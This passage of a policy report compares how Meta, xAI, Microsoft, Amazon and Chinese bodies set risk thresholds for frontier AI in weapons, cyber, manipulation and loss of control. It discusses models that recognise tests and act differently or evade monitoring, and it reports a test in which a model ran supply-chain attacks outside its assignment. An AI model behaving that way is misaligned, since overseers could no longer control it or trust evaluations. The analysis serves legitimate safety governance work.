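Meta's staff, sometimes with outside experts, start by choosing a catastrophic outcome to prevent, such as attackers automatically exploiting critical flaws in popular software and causing large-scale casualties or financial loss. They then write "threat scenarios" that could lead to it. In the scenario for this outcome, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find, much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without frontier AI. The staff then work out which abilities the model would need and test for them. Meta expects this approach to last because the outcomes will change less than the models.

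Meta's framework has eight outcomes: three for cyber, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control. Its four criteria for including an outcome are almost the same as OpenAI's five, except that Meta has no separate criterion for measurability. Meta gives no number for "large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss".

Meta lists two other dangers for further research. One is radiological and nuclear weapons, where Meta thinks access to materials is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The other is physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones to injure people.

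Meta has no category for manipulation, but one of its cyber outcomes covers large-scale fraud in which AI invents personas, chooses victims and slowly wins their trust. A campaign that used the same methods to sway an election would fall outside the framework. This gap is surprising because Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where such a campaign might well spread. Meta does say that it handles harms that don't meet its four criteria through other safety processes.

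For loss of control, Meta focuses on two safeguards whose failure could allow disasters, rather than listing the disasters themselves. These safeguards are the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the ability to monitor it afterwards. A model could defeat evaluation by recognising tests and behaving differently in them. Evaluation could also fail without any deception, if AI sped up research so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test them. Meta therefore includes automated AI research under loss of control.

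Meta also suggests a test for whether AI progress has accelerated substantially. Within an 18-month period, models would have to reach the top scores on at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release. An outsider could check this, unlike most definitions of acceleration, but the result depends on how hard the benchmarks are.

### When a model reaches one of Meta's thresholds

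Meta rates each model's risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower before it adds safeguards. The risk is high if deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. It is critical if merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or if deployment would make possible a scenario that could not otherwise happen and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned form of release.

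Meta's announcement called the new framework more rigorous than the old one, which is true of the trigger for rating a model high or critical. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, which meant being essential to it. Now it only has to be a material factor, so more models should qualify.

The required responses have changed less than their new labels imply. The instruction for a critical model went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for a high model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But Meta may proceed only after it has shown that safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level, and the 2025 version already required Meta to stop development only if it could not mitigate the risk. More worryingly, Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights from theft only as far as is "commercially practicable", a condition it doesn't attach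 to high models, which are less dangerous.

Meta illustrates some of its limits with numbers. In cyber, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that succeeds less than 75% of the time in every type of challenge is rated moderate or lower. A model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so it can reach this limit even if most attempts fail. Meta deliberately makes these first tests sensitive. A model that reaches 75% in any type is provisionally rated high, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. The high rating stands if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarms.

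Meta also gives an example of how well its safeguards have to work, using BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical range of tricks to get round its safeguards. A model that met both minimums could still give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions when testers used these tricks. How dangerous that would be depends on which questions it answered. Meta says it may raise the minimums for more capable models or riskier forms of release.

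### Open release

Many of Meta's past models have been free to download, which makes its limits harder to meet. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and Meta can't withdraw it if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

Meta rates a model for a particular form of release. For a closed product, it considers attackers who can send the model any message, and for an open release it also considers attackers who can retrain the model. Its testers likewise retrain the model on dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become.

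The same model could therefore be rated moderate risk as a chatbot and high risk if its weights are released. Meta allows the open release of a high-risk model if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, but few known safeguards still work after a model is retrained. In practice, the high threshold probably comes close to banning the release of a model's weights, while a closed version could still be released with filters and monitoring.

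### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, built its framework around limits on test scores and then dropped them. METR noted in its December 2025 survey that xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, relied on numerical benchmarks much more than most developers did.

In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) divided severe risks into malicious use and loss of control, as xAI had in August. It set one limit for each:

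- For malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- For loss of control, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The first measures how often a safeguard works and the second measures a propensity, so neither is a capability threshold. They aren't risk thresholds either, because the scores don't measure how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be.

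Suppose the biology and chemistry test had 200 restricted questions. A model that answered nine of them would pass with a score of 4.5%. The score would be the same whether those answers gave basic textbook facts, which might pose negligible risk, or explained the steps where would-be attackers usually fail, which could pose a high risk.

The limit on dishonesty is less closely connected to the danger it is meant to control. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong and in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lies to please a user is unreliable, but that doesn't make it likely to resist shutdown. A model with dangerous aims might also do well on MASK if it recognised the test, and xAI acknowledged in its framework that models may behave differently when they do. A 50% limit is very loose even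 for ordinary lying.

xAI didn't keep to this limit for long. About a week after publishing the August framework, it announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to the LessWrong post, xAI didn't directly acknowledge that this broke its rule. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be good reasons to think the release was safe, but the framework had no exception for them.

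One advantage of the numbers was that anyone could compare the limit with the score and see that xAI had exceeded it. This is no longer possible because xAI (2026) removed both limits in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI now promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it refers to risk tiers and safety margins without describing either. If a risk is too high, xAI may restrict some of the model's functions to trusted partners or assess the model again.

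Meta has also adopted an example limit on the same benchmark, MASK, requiring a score of at least 40% once a model reaches certain levels of capability. It combines this with tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, which relate more directly to the danger in question.

The new xAI framework covers the EU Code's four specified risks and has a section on how xAI deals with each except manipulation. The company had already begun testing for manipulation, however. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cybersecurity in its assessment of dangerous capabilities.

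xAI's view of offensive cyber also changed quickly. In December it reported that its models were less capable than a human professional, so it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give meaningful help with finding targets, developing attacks and running whole campaigns. It now describes filters, monitoring and training against attempts to bypass refusals. But without a threshold, a reader can't tell what level of hacking ability would make xAI hold a model back.

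### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shares its name with OpenAI's document for regulators but is a separate policy. The original February 2025 version tracked three capabilities: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber and advanced autonomy. The February 2026 update added loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's change log links the update to the EU Code and the laws in California and New York, which is good evidence that regulation is influencing which risks companies list.

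The two new categories don't have thresholds yet. Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. In the meantime, it bans customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

The other three each have four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In CBRN, for example, a model is rated high if it meaningfully helps someone with a general scientific education develop and deliver a known weapon, or helps an expert develop and deliver a novel one.

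Microsoft's treatment of autonomy is unusually detailed because it measures the length of the tasks a model can complete.

| Level | What the model can do on its own |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks that take a person a few hours, with help when something complicated goes wrong |
| High | A range of general tasks that take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
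| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Under Microsoft's framework, a model rated high or critical needs further review, stronger security, and safeguards that bring its rating down to medium or low. If Microsoft can't achieve that, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

This rule makes sense for weapons, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents gives little help to someone who wants to make one. It is harder to apply to autonomy. A model that can do several days of programming would lose much of its value if safeguards limited it to a few hours of work. Microsoft could monitor the model or limit its access to sensitive systems, but those measures wouldn't shorten the tasks it can complete, which the levels are based on.

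Microsoft first screens models with general benchmarks in areas such as reasoning and software engineering, and runs the full assessment only if the results suggest frontier capabilities. It repeats this screening at least every six months. The framework covers models that Microsoft builds itself and those it retrains with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Microsoft may also consider how much risk a model adds beyond existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Its baseline can therefore shift, as Alder's did.

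### Amazon

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has three risk categories: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon still used only these categories when it later tested its model Nova 2.0 Lite. The framework doesn't cover loss of control or manipulation.

Each category has a single threshold. In CBRN, a model reaches it by giving interactive, expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 10% would be alarming but might not meet this standard. A model that helped only experts would not meet it either, even if it helped them design a new weapon. Similarly, a model reaches the cyber threshold by enabling someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks that use them.

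If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it publicly without safeguards. Senior executives have to approve the safeguards and then decide whether to release the model.

Amazon treats autonomy as a danger only when it leads to automated AI research. Its threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. This is close to Microsoft's critical level, but Amazon has no equivalent of Microsoft's high level to warn that a model is approaching the threshold.

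The response also fits this danger poorly, because a rule against releasing a model doesn't restrict its use in Amazon's own research. Amazon promises to improve security for such a model, but not to pause development. METR's survey lists Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among those with conditions for halting development.

### Chinese frameworks

The most detailed Chinese document is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. It is a proposal for developers of general-purpose models, who are not legally required to follow it.

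The framework sets yellow lines as early-warning thresholds and red lines as thresholds for intolerable risk. A developer can deploy a model below the yellow lines as usual, with monitoring. A model between the yellow and red lines needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both. The yellow lines are similar to Google's alert thresholds, except that crossing one already calls for limits on release.

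The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and several forms of loss of control, including self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Persuasion therefore gets the same treatment as weapons. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion three months earlier.

The laboratory tested leading models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, because they were good at changing people's views, but none had crossed it for cyber or uncontrolled AI research. This shows that a developer can set a threshold for persuasion and test models against it. But many of those models were already widely available, so the yellow line came too late to control their release. A line that most models have crossed also doesn't help a developer decide which ones need the most attention.

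A cybersecurity standards committee published the first edition of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The second edition followed a year later under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework covers many risks besides severe ones and groups them by whether they come from the technology itself, from how people use it, or from its wider effects on society.

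Most of the five categories appear in this list. The framework warns that AI could help people without expertise to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that attackers could use it against computer networks. It treats fabricated news and "cognitive warfare" as threats to what people believe. It also warns that a future AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second edition proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, but it doesn't set a capability threshold at which a developer must withhold a model.

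China's national framework guides regulators and the people who write technical standards, but it isn't legally binding. The country's binding rules for generative AI services deal mainly with illegal content, personal data and registration with the authorities. They don't require a company to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

Chinese companies have also made safety commitments. METR's index of frontier safety policies includes an article from Carnegie, a think tank, on how China's AI Safety Commitments mirror the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and the article's title names DeepSeek among the firms involved. But outsiders can't tell from a promise to manage severe risks how much risk a company will accept. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai by June 2026.

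### Which categories each developer covers

In this table, "threshold" means the current public text describes a level of capability or risk that calls for a response. "Mention" means the text names the danger without describing such a level.

| Developer | CBRN | Offensive cyber | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Threshold for chemical and biological; mention of the rest | Threshold | Absent, apart from scams under cyber | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control |
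| xAI | Mention | Mention | Mention | Mention | Absent |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Mention | Mention | Threshold |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Threshold, for AI research only |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Threshold for chemical and biological | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | No framework | No framework | No framework | No framework | No framework |

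## Where the risk categories agree and differ

In the latest edition of its comparison of company frameworks, published on 9 December 2025, METR examined twelve policies. The dangers they covered most often were automated AI research, offensive cyber operations and help with biological weapons. Some also covered self-replication, persuasion, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

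The table shows how many policies named each danger in METR's list. It also shows which companies have since added a danger, in some cases only in a document for regulators.

| Category | Policies naming it in December 2025 | Companies that have added it since |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, or at least biological weapons | 11 of 12 | None |
| Offensive cyber | 10 of 12 | None |
| Automated AI research | 6 of 12 | Meta |
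| Loss of control, misalignment or self-replication | 4 of 12 | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 of 12 | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |

The companies agree more on how to respond to a dangerous model than on how to recognise one. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, and eleven describe how the company protects model weights. Only seven describe testing meant to draw out everything a model can do. Two companies with identical thresholds could therefore reach different results if one tests more thoroughly.

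### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most frameworks distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping an expert make a new one. Help for novices increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while help for experts could make a single attack much worse. Companies differ on who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, and what baseline to compare that help with.

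| Company | Novice, known weapon | Expert, new weapon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful" help for people with a basic technical background | A "highly dangerous" new threat | Tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | "Significantly" helps similar people make weapons with catastrophic potential | Replaces a rare specialist on a well-funded team | AI models of 2023 for new weapons, none for known ones |
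| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources | No separate threshold | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful" help for someone with a scientific education | "Meaningful" help for someone with a doctorate | May include other available models |
| Amazon | Lets a non-expert "reliably" make and use a weapon | No threshold | Public research and tools, such as internet search |
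| Magic | Lets a non-expert make a "viable pandemic agent" | Lets an expert make a new biological threat | None |
| G42 | Helps someone with only introductory biology | Helps design weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage" | None |

Magic's novice threshold is much harder to reach than OpenAI's because it requires a weapon that could cause a pandemic, and few known weapons could. Helping an amateur make a nerve agent could meet OpenAI's threshold but would not count toward Magic's, which covers only biology.

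Google DeepMind's framework classifies attackers by their resources, whereas most of the other frameworks classify them by education. Resources and education usually go together, but a rich group with no scientists would count as novices under OpenAI's framework and might have too many resources to meet Google DeepMind's definition of a low-resource attacker. A chemist with a doctorate and no money would meet that definition but isn't a novice.

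The baselines will diverge further as AI improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a certain weapon with a search engine, 3% with last year's free AI model and 4% with a new one. The new model quadruples the chance compared with a world without generative AI, but raises it by only a third compared with what is already available. Amazon's wording allows the smaller figure if a free AI model counts as one of the "existing tools".

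A fixed baseline prevents this drift but becomes harder to reproduce. To compare a new model with 2021 tools, an evaluator has to keep the control group away from AI, including the AI-written answers that search engines now show. Anthropic's 2023 baseline is easier to recreate if the old models are still available.

The frameworks also differ on nuclear and radiological weapons. Google, Microsoft and Amazon include them in their CBRN thresholds, and the EU Code and SB 53 include them in their definitions. OpenAI and Meta are still studying them, and Anthropic has dropped them from its voluntary policy.

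OpenAI's argument about classified knowledge and scarce materials is strong for nuclear weapons but weak for radiological devices, which can spread ordinary radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. METR's reason for leaving radiological devices out of its template, that they would probably kill fewer people, is better. But SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a company that must comply with it can't exclude them as easily on that basis.

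### Can anyone tell when a novice threshold is reached?

The best evidence on how much AI helps novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

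Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced a novice's chances of success or more than doubled them.

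The trial is strong evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, and this one had fewer than 80.

Whether the models in the trial reached a threshold depends on which company's threshold is used. Amazon's requires a non-expert to succeed "reliably", and a completion rate of about 5% falls far short of that. OpenAI's requires "meaningful" help. Doubling a novice's chance of making a weapon would surely qualify, and the trial's results don't rule out an effect that large. The trial's baseline was the internet of 2025, which is close to Amazon's baseline but four years later than OpenAI's. The trial studied only novices, so it provides no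 evidence about the thresholds for experts.

Anthropic was referring to this trial when it described laboratory results as ambiguous. The trial took place around the time that Anthropic and OpenAI first added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had reached the novice threshold. The result doesn't necessarily mean that they acted too early, because a determined attacker could practise for longer than the volunteers did, and newer models may help more. The trial shows that a model's passing a written biology test is a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory with its help, so a company that relies on such tests is using a precautionary trigger. That is reasonable as long as the company doesn't describe the trigger as a measurement of uplift.

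### Offensive cyber

Cyber thresholds differ in how much damage an attack must do, how well defended its target must be, and how much a human may contribute.

| Text | Scale | Target | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger operations | "Reasonably hardened", or any with useful flaws | Model automates the attack or the search for flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Many" critical systems, in one version of the test | "Hardened" | None, or only a broad goal |
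| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale" | Not specified | Model assists |
| Microsoft, High | "Highly disruptive or destructive" | Includes critical infrastructure | Model assists someone with low to medium skill |
| Amazon | Not specified | Software with new, "high-value" flaws | Model assists someone with undergraduate knowledge |
| Magic | Breaks critical infrastructure, among other tests | Infrastructure and government secrets | Model assists an expert or a talented student |
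| G42 | "Critical damage" | "Unsecured or secured" | Model automates the attack |
| EU Code | "Large-scale sophisticated" | Includes critical systems | Model assists or automates |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not specified | No meaningful human oversight |

A threshold based on hard targets measures a model's skill rather than the harm it could do. A model that cannot break into a bank might still be able to attack 100,000 small businesses with outdated software in a weekend. G42's wording covers this model if the damage is critical. Google's threshold could also cover it, since it depends on expected harm. The model would fall below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires the ability to attack well-defended targets or devise new strategies against them, but it might reach High by automating the search for useful flaws.

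Magic's threshold is unusual because it includes costs. A model reaches it if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure, or if it gives a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing power a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could test the first condition by comparing the cost of a model's work with what a security firm charges. For most of the other thresholds, the evaluator has to decide what counts as uplift.

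Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how much the target matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

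These attempts are strong evidence that a model can carry out a long attack with no human help, but much weaker evidence that it could do so against hardened targets, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The same result would therefore be strong evidence that a model meets G42's threshold, which includes unsecured targets, but would not establish whether it meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. Meta's test, in which a model must avoid every standard alarm on a realistic corporate network, would provide better evidence on OpenAI's threshold.

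### Why Anthropic's main policy has no cyber limit

Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, is the only leading developer whose voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. In the 2025 version of that policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic said it had not set one because it didn't yet know where the threshold should be. It also thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary by the time models reached the threshold, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

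The argument from defence is serious, because a model that finds a flaw can help fix it as well as exploit it. Google makes a similar point when it argues that cyber abilities don't justify its strictest security. But the argument only works if defenders repair flaws before attackers use them, so it supports giving defenders early access. A company still needs a way to decide which models require such access.

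Anthropic may also think a cyberattack would fall short of the high bar for catastrophe in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's February Risk Report likewise covers only "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on Don't Worry About the Vase, understands the argument that cyber risk isn't catastrophic enough on its own but finds it odd to leave cyber risk out. He thinks a company has to deal with it in practice.

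Anthropic dealt with cyber risk outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, by restricting access to Mythos Preview. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the system card's statement that this decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company later cited the thousands of serious flaws the model had found as evidence that the four risk categories it proposed for legislation, including cyber, were not hypothetical.

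The cyber tiers in the company's compliance framework could supply the missing limit, but then readers could no longer rely on the main policy for the company's most important limits.

### Three meanings of autonomy and loss of control

Frameworks use "autonomy" and "loss of control" to cover three things: whether a model can automate AI research, whether it can evade human oversight, and whether it tends to misbehave. A model can have one of these traits without the others. For example, a model that often tries to deceive people but always gets caught would do little damage, although its behavior would be a worrying sign about how its developer trains models.

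In this table, a "limit" is a threshold that calls for a response, even if the company describes it as exploratory.

| Text | Automates research | Can evade oversight | Tends to misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | Limit | Part of the limit for misaligned AI | Evidence only |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Limit | Research topic | Research topic |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Mention | Limit, combined with general ability | No limit |
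| Google DeepMind | Limit | Limit | Evidence only |
| Meta | Limit | Limit | Example test score |
| Microsoft | Limit | Mention | No limit |
| Amazon | Limit | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Absent | Mention | Limit until June 2026 |
| EU Code | Possible source of risk | Possible source of risk | Possible source of risk |
| SB 53 | Absent | Only if it could cause mass harm | Absent |

Research automation has the most thresholds, but they differ in how much the automation can cost. Microsoft's critical level requires a model to automate AI research at a "fraction" of the cost of human labour. Google's requires roughly equal cost, and Anthropic's allows up to about five times as much. A model that could replace every researcher at twice the cost of human labour would reach Anthropic's threshold but neither of the others. Anthropic's threshold makes more sense as a warning, since a company racing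 its competitors might pay double for researchers who work around the clock, and AI costs tend to fall.

Google's wording also leaves some doubt about how much work a model must automate. Its threshold is a model that can replace "any team" working on AI capabilities. This could mean every team or at least one team, which might be small and do routine work. Anthropic avoids the ambiguity by referring to its entire set of research scientists and engineers.

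The companies seem to have borrowed from each other in describing how models might evade oversight. Google's 2025 framework had two levels for stealth. The higher one described a model that could undermine human control even when its developer monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google dropped that level in April 2026. A month later, OpenAI published a top tier for loss of control in which monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" an escape, which is close to Google's old wording. Google's remaining level is lower than OpenAI's second tier. It requires a model only to get around "basic" oversight, while OpenAI's tier requires it to evade several kinds of detection reliably.

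Magic's policy, from the same group of frameworks, covers a model's narrower ability to keep itself running and pay for copies of itself through cybercrime if someone gives it its own weights and tells it to. This tests only ability, since a model could pass without any tendency to try to escape.

Companies use good behaviour as a reason to accept a model, but hardly any text sets limits on a model's disposition. Anthropic recommends that developers of powerful models show evidence that the models are not prone to deceive or sabotage. Google can accept a model that reaches Google's stealth level without further deployment safeguards if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Neither company publishes a rate of misbehaviour that would require it to stop.

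This gives a lot of weight to tests of behaviour, which can disagree. In OpenAI's test with a forbidden shortcut, GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach a victim by tampering with software that the victim relies on.

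The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, so these rates don't show how often the released product would do this. They also don't prove that OpenAI's test was wrong, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. But a company that had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that Astra was the safer model and relaxed its safeguards.

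Disposition is hard to measure, so relying entirely on a single score, as xAI did with its test of dishonesty, is unwise. Counting good behaviour as a safeguard requires caution for the same reason. A limit on a model's ability to evade oversight is safer because it applies even if the model seems well behaved.

The result also shows a gap between risk categories, because most cyber thresholds describe what a model enables a person to do, while a supply-chain attack that nobody requested is partly a loss of control. SB 53 handles this better than most company frameworks because it covers cyberattacks by a model acting alone, provided the attack could cause enough damage.

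### Should persuasion have a limit?

The frameworks differ most on persuasion. Google has an exploratory threshold, OpenAI relies on monitoring after release, and Amazon does not cover it. Google's threshold requires a model to change both beliefs and behaviour, while the EU Code covers a change in either. A model that made millions of people distrust vaccines without changing how many got vaccinated could fall under the Code but not meet Google's threshold.

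*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donation result is more important for risk thresholds because it measures what people did. Someone who tells a researcher that they have changed their mind may change it back the next day, but a donor has given up money. The comparison with professionals also matters, because if AI were only as good as an average volunteer, a campaign could get the same effect by recruiting more volunteers. A system that outperforms experts and can hold thousands of conversations at once gives a campaign a capability it could not easily buy before.

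Like other tests on volunteers, the study doesn't show that AI can change the result of an election. Persuading someone to give to charity is also different from manipulating them. A canvasser who honestly describes a good cause has done nothing wrong, and the Code covers only the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour.

That difference is the best argument for handling persuasion after release. A filter can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for them, but a harmful argument about taxes is hard to recognise, because an honest campaigner and a foreign influence operation might ask for the same text. The pattern of coordinated accounts gives the operation away, and it appears only after release. A strict limit on persuasive ability could also make a model worse at teaching or at encouraging people to take their medicine.

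Google gives two further reasons against requiring expensive security for models at its manipulation level. It argues that the harm would develop more slowly than in its other categories, and that society has ways to defend itself. For instance, journalists can expose a campaign, and people can learn to distrust a source. These reasons are weaker in the last week before an election, or when the target is a single official who has to make a decision that afternoon.

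A more basic limitation of monitoring is that a company can watch the accounts on its own service, but not what people do with a model they have downloaded. Someone can also use the company's service to write a few hundred messages and then post them on another platform, where only that platform can see the pattern. OpenAI's preference for monitoring therefore suits a company that keeps control of its models, but would make little sense for a model whose weights are released.

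A persuasion threshold could determine which safeguards a company needs before release, such as monitoring for coordinated campaigns or a closed release for models above a certain level, without banning persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that "better than a human expert" would be a poor threshold, since AI had already passed it in their tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory had the same problem with its yellow line for persuasion. A more useful threshold would be based on how well a model persuades people of false claims, or how much of its effect remains when people know they are talking to an AI.

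The case for setting some limit before release is stronger than the case for setting none. One argument for monitoring is that persuasion tests can't predict the harm from a campaign. But biology tests can't predict the harm from an attack either, and companies still use them to decide when to be more careful.

### Substance, labels or legal compliance

Company frameworks covered biological weapons, cyber and AI research before the EU Code or SB 53 existed, which suggests that companies did not first adopt these categories to comply with either. The companies also describe similar scenarios, such as a novice making a known weapon, and have built similar safeguards. Anthropic reports that some other developers now use filters similar to its own for biological weapons. These filters cost money and block some legitimate requests, so a company that runs them is doing more than copying a category's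 name from another framework.

This agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies didn't reach it independently. Anthropic claims credit for encouraging OpenAI and Google to adopt "broadly similar" frameworks within a few months of its own. OpenAI's followed after three months and Google's after eight. Anthropic may be claiming too much credit, since Google had its own researchers working on these dangers, but employees move between these companies and read each other's documents. If the first framework overlooked a danger, the others could easily have overlooked it too.

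Companies' coverage of harmful manipulation looks much more like legal compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic now list it only in their documents for regulators, and Microsoft and xAI have added it without setting a threshold. Google and NVIDIA are the exceptions, since both covered it before enforcement of the Code began, and Google had done its own research on the subject. OpenAI and Anthropic treat nuclear and radiological weapons similarly, including them in their definitions for regulators but setting no clear limit for them in their voluntary policies.

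A company doesn't necessarily neglect a risk category that appears only in a legal document. Anthropic's approach to cyber is the clearest example. Amazon's public framework omits some categories, but this is weak evidence of neglect, since Amazon signed the EU Code and may cover all four risks in a version that only the AI Office sees.

The shared category name "loss of control" comes largely from the law, and companies use it to cover different risks. Automated research is a separate category at Amazon, part of autonomy at Microsoft, and part of loss of control at Meta. A regulator who checked only for a "loss of control" heading would find one at Microsoft, which has no threshold for loss of control, but not at Amazon, which has a threshold for automated research. Concern about loss of control predates the shared name, though. Google added deceptive alignment to its framework five months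 before the EU published the final Code, and Meta's tests of whether a model can defeat evaluation and monitoring are more specific than anything the Code requires.

The companies therefore agree in substance on biology, cyber and automated research, though their limits for the last two differ. They agree that loss of control is dangerous but not on what to measure, and most of them agree on little about manipulation beyond what to call it. The Code could change that, because it requires measurable tiers for all four of its risks. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI don't state in their public frameworks what level of manipulative ability would make them hold back a model, but the AI Office can ask them.

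## How much risk each framework accepts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, but none has published what probability of catastrophe it would accept once safeguards are in place. They use phrases such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize", and a few people at each company decide what these phrases mean for a particular model.

### Standards for the remaining risk

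| Text | Standard | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Residual risk stays within "acceptable" levels, allowing for a safety margin | The same people; the board of OpenAI's Irish company oversees systemic risk for EU purposes |
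| Anthropic's own decisions | The benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic's recommendation to the industry | A "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely | Ideally, outside bodies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | The increase in the likelihood of harm is at an "acceptable level" | "The appropriate governance function" |
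| EU Code | Every systemic risk, and all of them together, are acceptable by the provider's own criteria | The provider, whose reasons the AI Office can challenge |

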